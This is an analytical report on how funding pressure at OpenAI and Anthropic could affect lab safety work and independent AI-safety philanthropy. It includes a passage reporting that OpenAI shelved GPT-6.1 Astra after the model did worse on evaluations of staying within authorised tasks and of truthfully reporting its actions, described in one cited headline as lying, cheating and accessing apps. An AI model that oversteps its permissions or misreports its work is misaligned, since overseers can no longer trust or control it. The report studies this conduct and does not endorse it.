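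Some people left as their projects shrank. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) counts at least 11 senior departures between April and July, including the heads of Sora and of OpenAI's science project. Three people who had run OpenAI's Stargate data centre programme went to Meta. One executive resigned because of ill health, not the cuts. The article also lists hardware among the projects that OpenAI downgraded, but in December the company was still paying to develop its own chip and a consumer device.

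In November, during the stall, OpenAI disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers to other teams. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, OpenAI did this because it now thinks general-purpose models are a better way to control robots. Saving money may also have been a reason, but nothing in the report suggests that it was the main one.

### The instruction to put revenue first

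On December 3 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that revenue had replaced the number of users as the company's "north star". He wrote that employees should consider how a project would affect revenue before starting it and that most projects should take about six months, adding that "two years is an eternity in AI". *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report on the memo.

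The memo's exact measure is time-discounted revenue, in which money counts for less the later it arrives. Suppose one project would bring in $100 million in six months and another $150 million in two years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, they are worth $95 million and $124 million today, so the slower project is better. At 50% a year, they are worth $82 million and $67 million, so the faster one is better. Bloomberg did not report the discount rate, but Brockman's preference for six-month projects suggests a high one.

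A rule like this discourages research with distant or uncertain benefits, even if the total budget stays the same. The studies of venture capital and university science found a similar shift towards commercial work when money was scarce. However, the memo makes exceptions for long-term work such as AI drug development, which OpenAI will keep funding. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026) adds that the company's most sustained investment will go to keeping its general reasoning models at the frontier. Brockman expects those models to be the most important source of revenue over the next two years.

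So the memo puts more pressure on side projects than on frontier research. It is also partly preparation for OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public in 2027. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported in May that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, was worried about missed revenue targets and growing commitments (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*). The company might have written much the same memo even if sales had met the autumn target.

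### Computing plans and model releases didn't shrink

OpenAI's computing plans grew during the year. In February it told investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. A July presentation put computing and infrastructure at $856 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Part of the increase may be because the July figure includes more kinds of spending. Both figures predate the stall, so they don't show how OpenAI responded to it. But the reports from early December still describe commitments of about $750 billion and mention no cancellations.

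OpenAI released GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November, and is preparing a family of models for specialised markets such as cybersecurity. 虎嗅 reports that in the four weeks to October 18, each active OpenAI researcher ran 1.68 times as many experiments as in the previous year's baseline. The median researcher's daily use of AI agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October.

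The shortfall may limit OpenAI's computing power by affecting its suppliers before OpenAI makes any cuts itself. Oracle has borrowed heavily to fulfil a contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion, and in early December the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI is leasing, and Nvidia's finances came under scrutiny in late November, partly for unrelated reasons. If lenders charge these companies more or turn them away, some of OpenAI's data centres could open late even though OpenAI has $130 billion in cash.

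### Anthropic over the same months

Anthropic's revenue kept growing while OpenAI's stood still, and in November it completed a record share sale.

| $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Revenue, third quarter | 10 | 17 |
| Operating loss, third quarter | 13.5 | 0.6 |
| Annualised revenue, end of September | 50 | 71 |
| Latest annualised revenue | 50 (end of November) | 81 (end of October) |

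The revenue figures exaggerate Anthropic's lead because the companies count cloud sales differently. OpenAI's annualised revenue in September was close to $70 billion by Anthropic's method, almost level with Anthropic's. But Anthropic really has grown faster since then, adding $10 billion in October alone, while OpenAI added almost nothing in two months.

Customers evidently hadn't lost interest in AI, so the fall in OpenAI's revenue growth looks mostly like a problem at one company. It should do little to slow progress at the frontier, because Anthropic and Google are competing so closely with OpenAI. The fundraising trouble was only partly specific to OpenAI. Investors had become nervous about the whole industry in October, but they still funded Anthropic. One investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI."

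### Why it's too early to measure the effect on research

OpenAI's stall had lasted only two months by the end of November, and the memo came out days later. The company had already paid for most of the work behind GPT-6.2. It has probably also started work on the models it will release in early 2027, using chips it would have to pay for anyway. If the shortfall slows its research, its models probably won't show the effect before the second half of 2027.

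GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on one test of AI coding agents, according to Huxiu (虎嗅). So OpenAI's progress on an important product may have slowed before its finances got worse, and the weak model may then have contributed to the weak sales.

After its revenue came in 20% below expectations and its funding round only half filled, OpenAI changed its rules for choosing projects but kept its frontier research and computing contracts. This fits the earlier prediction that a lab with large reserves would protect its main research at first. It is much weaker evidence of what a lab with six months of cash would cut.

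OpenAI hopes to list its shares in the first half of 2027. Before it does, it will have to publish detailed accounts, which should show whether its spending on research compute is still growing. Until then, a postponed data centre would be stronger evidence of a coming slowdown than anything in the memo, because OpenAI would need that capacity to train larger models in 2028 and 2029.

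## Whether labs would cut safety work first

A lab that protects its frontier research during a funding shock has to cut spending elsewhere, and safety work is an obvious candidate. Whether such cuts would leave safety work underfunded depends partly on what "underfunded" means.

### Three meanings of "underfunded"

Safety work can be called underfunded if it gets less money than before, a smaller share of the budget than capability research, or less than the risks warrant.

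Suppose a lab's research budget falls from $100 million to $60 million, and its safety spending falls from $5 million to $4 million. Safety work loses a fifth of its money, but its share of the budget rises from 5% to 6.7%. Capability research still gets 14 times as much. If the lab needs to spend $10 million a year on safety to manage the risks of its models, safety work was underfunded before the cut and is more underfunded after it, despite its larger share. The lab may need less safety work, though, if it builds less capable models.

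A growing lab can spend more on safety work while giving it a smaller share of the research budget. If the research budget rises from $100 million to $400 million and safety spending rises from $5 million to $10 million, safety's share falls from 5% to 2.5%.

### What labs spend on safety now

No frontier lab publishes yearly accounts of its safety spending, so outsiders have to rely on snapshots and rough counts.

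Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how labs divide their computing power. Anthropic also provided the most precise figure, estimating that safety work used about 6% of its research compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research done by AI models used about 12%. If 6% was typical of the first half of 2026, when Anthropic spent roughly $6.5 billion on research compute, safety computing cost about $390 million in that period. But one week may not be typical, Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety, and the figure leaves out salaries.

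When OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026, it estimated that new safety monitoring required about 20% extra computing (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Checking what models do as they work makes current research safer, but it isn't research into better safety methods, so the 20% can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%.

Staff numbers are even rougher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated in March that four labs had 373 safety staff, or about 3.4% of their employees, but the count had no clear definition of a safety job. The labs also differ widely, with press reports putting OpenAI's safety staff at around 200 and xAI's at two or three. Headcounts will become less informative as AI models do more of the work. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models increasingly perform its safety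 research (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Google DeepMind and Meta publish no comparable figures. Counts of research papers are a poor substitute, because labs have more reason to keep capability research secret. Labs also don't disclose how they divide safety money between testing current products and studying future systems. If a lab halved its long-term safety research, the public might not find out until the researchers left.

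### Why labs might cut safety first

Much safety research will not earn any money soon. Research on controlling models far more capable than today's would do badly under the preference for short, revenue-raising projects in OpenAI's December memo. According to the memo, using computing power more efficiently would free more of it for earning revenue, which gives managers a reason to question anything that adds 20% to the computing bill.

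Safety tests can also delay a release, and the delay may cost much more than the testers. Suppose a new model would add 10% to a lab's revenue of $50 billion a year. Holding it back six weeks for tests would cost the lab about $580 million, while employing 200 safety staff at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year. A lab short of money might therefore shorten the tests long before it dismissed anyone.

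Competition adds to this pressure. Industry insiders told Axios that the race to lead in AI may be impossible to reconcile with safety (Mills 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). Customers don't always counter this pressure. *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein) reports that some of the two companies' start-up customers were worried when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to slow the pace of development.

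A lab's shareholders also can't lose more than the company is worth, so they bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a funding shock reduced a lab's value to $10 billion, a $500 billion disaster would cost its shareholders no more than a $10 billion one, and they would have even less to lose from taking risks as the lab neared bankruptcy.

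### Why labs might protect it

Some safety work makes the product better. A company that gives an AI agent access to its files wants the agent to do only what it was told and to report truthfully what it did. Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the company rather than in its new charitable fund because the research has "for-profit value" (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026).

Incidents can also be expensive. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline within three days, after Amazon reported a way around its safeguards, according to Huxiu's *最安全的AI公司，也守不住安全承诺* (2026). The investment research firm Morningstar later treated the episode as a financial risk. Anthropic's second-quarter sales were $11.5 billion. At that rate, losing half its revenue for two weeks would cost about $880 million, more than twice the estimate above for six months of safety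 computing.

The law requires some safety work. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, though the maximum fine is only $1 million per violation. Neither law requires labs to fund research on future systems.

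Cutting safety work would also save little money. At the rate above, all of Anthropic's safety computing costs about $0.8 billion a year, or 1% of the $70.7 billion in purchases and leases due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic has already committed to much of that computing power, so a cut would mostly free up chips rather than save cash. Moving all those chips to capability research would give that research about 6% more computing power and perhaps 4% more output, or about two extra weeks of progress a year.

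A loss of customers could even free up computing power for safety research for a while. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that can take extra computing power for safety from either its customers or its capability research. Taking it from customers does not delay new capabilities. In Gan's baseline case, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk was lower to begin with. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If customers leave on their own, the lab can use their chips for safety research without turning anyone away, but its managers would still have to choose that over using the chips to win the customers back.

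### Which safety work is most exposed

The arguments apply to different kinds of work.

| Kind of safety work | Main reason to keep it | Main reason to cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Making models follow instructions and respect limits | Customers notice failures | Little reason |
| Blocking misuse, such as cyberattacks | An incident can take a model off the market | Safeguards refuse some harmless requests |
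| Testing models before release | European law requires it | It delays sales |
| Monitoring AI agents inside the lab | It protects the lab's own systems | It uses a lot of computing power |
| Research on controlling much more capable models | Future products may need it | It may earn nothing for years |
| Preparing the company and society for advanced AI | It helps the lab's reputation | No product depends on it |

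A lab under financial pressure would probably keep the work in the first two rows, because it can't sell anything without it. It would keep testing and monitoring but might do less of both. The work in the last two rows is the most likely to be cut. A lab could therefore report a steady safety budget while ending its research on the largest risks.

### What a race model predicts when the prize shrinks

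The best-known model of rivals trading safety for speed comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

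Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival. If no team knows how capable any of them is, including itself, each of the n teams chooses:

s = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, μ = 1 and enmity (e) of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the race has a 60% chance of ending in disaster. More teams or greater enmity would raise that chance. Giving skill more weight (a higher μ) would lower it, because a team would then gain less by skimping on safety.

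The model can represent a smaller commercial prize, although it doesn't include budgets. Suppose every team gains 50 from safe AI, whoever builds it, and the winner earns another 50. A losing team misses out on half of the 100 it could have had, so e is 0.5. If the winner's extra earnings fall to 25, e falls to 25 ÷ 75, or one third, and safety rises to 0.6. If one of the five teams also drops out, safety rises to 0.75. On this reasoning, a crash that makes AI less profitable would make labs more careful.

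But a funding shock can also make losing worse. If the losing teams would run out of money and close, they might value a rival's success at 20 out of 100 instead of 50, which raises e to 0.8 and lowers safety to 0.25. For a lab with enough reserves to survive losing a round, the smaller prize may matter more than the harm from losing. A lab with six months of cash may have to close if it loses.

The result also changes if teams know each other's capabilities, as AI labs partly do from benchmark scores. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, again up to 1. With a lead of 0.1 and e at 0.5, safety is 0.2. A shock that halved the lead would halve the leader's safety level, and a shock that set back only its rivals would raise it. So a shock to the leading lab alone could be worse for safety than a shock to all labs that left the lead unchanged.

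The race model assumes a single decisive race in which safety always slows a team down. But labs release a new AI system every few months, and customers can leave a lab whose latest system behaved badly. The race model therefore applies better to safety work that delays a release than to safety work that improves the product.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month that OpenAI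 had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023. If it had secured roughly that many by July 2023, a fifth would be about 21,000. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million, and 21,000 would have been 1.2% of that.

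OpenAI wasn't short of money when it broke the promise. Its computing power nearly quadrupled in 2024. The team seems to have lost out because other groups at the company wanted the same chips for products and new models.

### Other retreats during the boom

OpenAI has since closed two more teams, AGI Readiness and, in February 2026, Mission Alignment. All three did work from the last two rows of the table. Staff may continue a closed team's work elsewhere in the company, but that work loses a leader who can argue for its budget.

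Anthropic weakened a safety commitment in the same month. Its 2023 safety policy required it to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. The version of February 24, 2026 replaced this requirement with a more flexible framework of plans, risk reports and outside scrutiny. According to Huxiu, Anthropic explained that the boundaries had turned out vaguer than expected and the strict rule was unworkable. That explanation has some merit. Anthropic had also raised $30 billion that month, so a lack of money can't have been the reason.

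Several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic in February too (Barrett 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, two months before receiving any shares. Coxon still considered Anthropic by far the most responsible lab, but thought no lab could stay safe while racing.

All of this happened while the labs' budgets were growing quickly. It supports the view that labs favor faster progress over safety when the two conflict, but it doesn't show what they would do if budgets fell. If competition caused these retreats, a shock that slowed every lab might ease some of the competitive pressure, but a lab that fell behind on its own would face more.

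### GPT-6.1 Astra and the delayed share sale

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, confirming on September 28, 2026 that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October, and people expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and the other whether it accurately reported its actions (Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

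This is the best evidence that a lab will sometimes put safety ahead of a release. However, OpenAI could afford to do so because it had released GPT-6 Astra that same month and its revenue was still growing quickly. The failed tests also measured things that business customers care about. A harder case would be a lab that was missing its sales targets and had a model that customers loved but that failed a test for some distant danger.

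Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave safety as the reason for delaying the company's share sale until 2027. He said in September that OpenAI needed the freedom to put its mission ahead of what was obviously good for its business and shareholders. Safety was probably not the only reason. Yildirim notes that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, had reportedly suggested months earlier that the company wait until 2027 for financial reasons.

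The December memo, written after OpenAI's revenue stalled, ranked revenue above user numbers, and the reported passages didn't mention safety. Yildirim takes it as a sign that safety is no longer the company's main priority, which reads too much into it. Delaying a stock market listing offers limited protection from investor pressure. A private company doesn't have to answer to the stock market, but OpenAI still depends on outside money, and private investors can also attach conditions to their funding.

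### Whether shareholders could make Anthropic cut safety

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all describe their purpose as benefiting humanity. Anthropic has done the most to write that purpose into its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

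Directors of a public benefit corporation have freedom to spend on safety. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, compares Anthropic with Twitter, whose directors had little choice but to accept Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). A public benefit corporation's directors could have weighed factors besides price. In a crash, Anthropic's board could likewise turn down a buyer who planned to close its safety teams, if the company had enough cash to continue alone.

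The same freedom lets directors cut safety spending if they think the company's survival serves its purpose better. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must also report periodically on how it has served the public. Anthropic's reports describe its efforts more than their results, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), so a shareholder who wanted to sue would have little evidence.

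Anthropic also divides voting power so that public investors can't take control:

- Ordinary shareholders have at most 49.9% of the general vote.
- The seven founders hold a single share with 50.1%. If most of them can't agree how to use it, it follows the way the public voted. It lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).
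- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a share that generally lets it elect a majority of the board.
- Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold shares without votes.

The trust has only limited control over its board majority. It elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders elect three. The trust has a say in nominating the seventh, but Ortutay reports that the nominee needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. The trustees also can't direct the company's daily decisions or set its budget. If they objected to a cut in safety spending, they would have to replace directors, and Gadinis doubts that they could always replace a majority.

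Critics have long asked who could overrule the trust. Its designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, to protect investors. A forum post, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In June, before the founders' special share became public, Fortune (2026) still reported that investors had the power to end the trust. With that share, outside investors can no longer outvote the founders, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

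OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 suggests how a lab's staff and investors might act when their money is at risk. The board dismissed Altman, but after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, he was back four days later and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Anthropic's staff might defend safety work more firmly, but they also own shares that would lose value in a crash.

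The founders are therefore the main protection for safety spending. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates their willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he reads it as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Once enough founders have left, the trust will have much more power. Mowshowitz considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its current members include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a global health executive, a national security expert and a physicist. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which will make it harder for investors to replace the board quickly (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

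These rules protect Anthropic well against shareholders who want it to spend less on safety, but much less well in a funding shock. The pressure would then come from suppliers demanding payment and investors holding back promised money, who don't need votes to apply it. No share class sets aside money for safety, so the founders would have to find it in whatever budget was left.

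## How a fall in AI wealth reaches independent safety research

Nonprofits, universities and government institutes also do safety work. They test the labs' models, investigate incidents and study problems that no product depends on. Much of their money comes from people who own shares in AI companies, so a crash could shrink their budgets even if every lab protected its own safety teams.

### Who pays for safety work outside the labs

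The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone.

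Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Just over $200 million of that came from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz, according to Tuna's account published by Stanford PACS. The couple invested early in Anthropic, and Moskovitz's fortune began with shares in Facebook, now Meta, which spends heavily on AI. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that they moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The nonprofit would still have less to give away if Anthropic's share price fell.

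Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that these pledges were worth $37.8 billion. At the price of Anthropic's share sale in November, they were worth $112 billion. A 70% fall would reduce them to about $34 billion, slightly below the March estimate. NDTV reports that staff have pledged shares worth billions more, which the company matches. But Pollard notes that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, and the money may go to global health or animal welfare instead of AI safety.

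Anthropic is also setting up a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion at its valuation on listing. For every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, the board can add another 2%, so the fund could grow much faster than the share price. It probably won't be a major funder of safety research. Anthropic says the fund might, for example, pay for help for workers who lose their jobs.

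The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owned shares worth $130 billion in October 2025. It promised $25 billion for medical research and "AI resilience" but gave no time frame (Fortune, 2026). In March 2026, OpenAI said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across those two areas as well as jobs and community programmes.

Labs make some grants directly. OpenAI gave about $7.5 million in early 2026 to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute has reported a budget of about £66 million a year. Taxes pay for most of its work, so a fall in share prices wouldn't affect it directly.

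| Funder | Recent amount | Dependence on AI share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion for AI safety and security in 2026 | Substantial, through its main donors |
| Anthropic's founders | Pledges worth $112 billion, for all causes | Almost complete |
| Anthropic's staff | Pledges worth billions, for all causes | Almost complete |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in a year, across four areas | Almost complete, but it spends little of its wealth |
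| Labs' own grants | Millions of dollars each | Indirect, through lab budgets |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | Little, unless a crash hurts public finances |

### Todd's argument about donors' wealth

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned in 2024 that a crash in AI shares could leave AI safety short of money. He noted that Nvidia's shares had fallen by about 60% in 2022, and that option prices implied a roughly 15% chance of another halving within a year, though another way of reading such prices gave about 5%. AI shares could crash even while models kept improving, for example if revenue merely failed to double in a year.

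Many safety donors own AI shares, and Todd expected their other investments to fall at the same time, so their wealth might halve. Safety groups would have to cancel projects, and critics might say the groups had fallen for a bubble, which would hurt morale and make fundraising even harder. Todd expected the funding shortage to be smaller than the one in 2023, which followed the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

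The sums involved have grown since then. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is truer of the growth that safety groups expect than of their current grants, since most of the Anthropic money hasn't arrived.

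### What happens to a $10 billion fund

Suppose a fund has $6 billion in AI shares and $4 billion in other assets. The AI shares fall by 70% and the other assets by 20%:

| | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI shares | $6.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Other assets | $4.0 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Total | $10.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Yearly giving at 5% | $500 million | $250 million |

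After a crash, the fund could reduce its giving gradually instead of halving it immediately. It could give 5% of its average value over the last three years. It could also make three-year grants, with a third of them ending each year. The next table compares these options, assuming that the fund's investments earn just enough to replace what it gives away.

| Year after the crash | Cut at once | Three-year average | Three-year grants |
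|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $250 million | $417 million | $333 million |
| 2 | $250 million | $333 million | $250 million |
| 3 | $250 million | $250 million | $250 million |

If the fund makes three-year grants, it has already promised $333 million for the first year, more than the $250 million it now plans to spend, so it makes no new grants that year. Most existing grantees keep their funding, but new organisations and grantees whose funding runs out that year get nothing.

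Cash reserves would help everyone for a while. If the fund had kept $1 billion of its other assets in cash, it could continue giving $500 million a year for two years without selling shares at low prices. If share prices hadn't recovered by then, it would have $4.2 billion left and could give only $210 million a year.

A donor who loses money can also keep giving at the same rate and run out sooner. Tuna says that she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", meaning that they plan to use up their wealth instead of preserving it. Ignoring investment returns, a donor with $10 billion could give $1 billion a year for ten years, or for five years after losing half the money. Keeping up that rate might be sensible for someone who expects the most dangerous period of AI development to come within five years.

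### Why giving might fall less than wealth

Coefficient Giving already has more money than its staff can give away well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by one of its staff, says that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A fund that can afford $500 million of grants but has the staff to assess only $300 million will give $300 million. If its budget halves to $250 million, its giving falls by only 17%.

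One commenter on the post doubted that staff were such a tight limit, and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The staff member replied that Coefficient Giving might agree but still judge the extra work less valuable than other grants, or lack the time to investigate it. They added that some groups want a wider range of donors, but that money from other sources is scarcer.

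Recent grants should protect some of the best-known groups for several years. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If Coefficient Giving honours these grants, a crash in January 2027 wouldn't affect Redwood's renewal until about the second half of 2028.

Even if Coefficient Giving halved its AI safety grants from $1 billion to $500 million, they would still be over 40% larger than in 2025. But many groups have been expanding to match the higher figure. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and would have to shrink if it couldn't replace its grant.

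### The case for holding AI shares anyway

A safety donor could avoid most of this risk by selling AI shares and buying bonds. The argument against selling is based on mission hedging, the strategy of holding assets that gain value when a problem gets worse, so that more money is available when it can do the most good. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran made a general version of this argument in 2017. For example, a foundation that fights pollution might invest in polluters.

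Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly over the next few years, and a dollar of safety work does three times as much good if it advances quickly. A donor with $10 billion in bonds has $10 billion either way. The same money in AI shares becomes $17 billion if AI advances quickly and $3 billion if it advances slowly. If a dollar does one unit of good when AI is slow, the expected good, in billions of units, is:

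bonds: ½ × 3 × 10 + ½ × 1 × 10 = 20

AI shares: ½ × 3 × 17 + ½ × 1 × 3 = 27

Both investments are worth $10 billion on average, but the shares do 35% more good because they pay off when safety money is most useful.

The possibility of a crash that doesn't slow AI much undermines this argument. The donor would then have only $3 billion when each dollar would do the most good. If that happened in a third of the futures in which AI advances quickly, the expected good from AI shares would fall to 20, the same as from bonds, and if it happened in more than a third, bonds would be better.

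That kind of crash is quite plausible, because higher interest rates or a price war between labs could push AI shares down without making any model worse. Even a funding shock in 2027 would probably delay progress by only 3 to 10 months. But Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, a period of very fast progress, which is the pattern expected under mission hedging.

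Anthropic shares are a particularly risky hedge because their value also depends on how one lab does. If Google or OpenAI took a commanding lead, AI might become more dangerous while Anthropic's shares fell. Shares in a mix of AI companies would track the technology more closely. A donor could also keep enough cash or short-term bonds to cover two or three years of grants and leave the rest in AI shares. That would protect grantees from a short crash and preserve much of the possible gain.

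Some people reject mission hedging because it gives safety donors a reason to want AI companies to succeed. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Another objection is that someone who thinks safety research can succeed only if AI slows down should want more money if it does slow down, and so should hold assets that do well when AI shares crash.

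### The collapse of FTX

Safety groups suddenly lost a major donor in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had launched the FTX Future Fund that February to support work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term problems. It planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly as much as $1 billion, in its first year. By September it had committed about $160 million.

On November 8, FTX stopped customers from withdrawing their money. The Future Fund's staff resigned two days later and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees had already hired people or turned down other offers because they were counting on the money.

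Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for replacement funding within days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, offered faster decisions, and a small nonprofit called Nonlinear offered emergency grants. But Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the affected fields while it decided how selective to be now that less money was available.

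Open Philanthropy was also poorer than a year earlier. Meta's shares fell by 64% in 2022 and reached their lowest point that November. Open Philanthropy had already cut its planned support that year for charities recommended by GiveWell, which focuses on global health, from $500 million to $350 million. This smaller cut is probably a better guide to an AI crash than FTX's collapse, because the donors lost part of their wealth to falling share prices. The Future Fund never returned, but Meta's shares almost tripled the following year.

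Grantees that had already received their money also risked losing it, because FTX's new managers asked them to return it to help repay customers and other creditors. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects in the effective altruism movement, agreed to pay about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Groups with unspent grants had to consider holding the money in case they had to return it.

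Donations of Anthropic shares are unlikely to cause the same problem. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares even if the AI industry collapsed. Grants from a lab itself carry more risk. Under American law, a trustee can sometimes recover gifts that a company made while insolvent in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, even without fraud.

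A pledge protects safety research much less than a completed gift does. Many pledges aren't legally binding, and an employee who planned to donate half of a $10 million shareholding might reconsider if its value fell to $3 million and they also lost their job.

### Who could fill a gap now

The OpenAI Foundation could replace the most lost funding. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's valuation reached $852 billion in March, including $122 billion of new investment. The Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI in October 2025, and 26% of the valuation without the new investment is around $190 billion. After a 70% fall, the Foundation would still have $57 billion, enough to give $1 billion a year for decades. But OpenAI isn't listed on a stock exchange yet, so the Foundation might struggle to find buyers for its shares during a crash. It would also be an awkward main funder for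 groups that investigate OpenAI.

METR couldn't accept some of the likely replacement funding. The nonprofit told Transformer that it doesn't take money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI does accept money from large labs.

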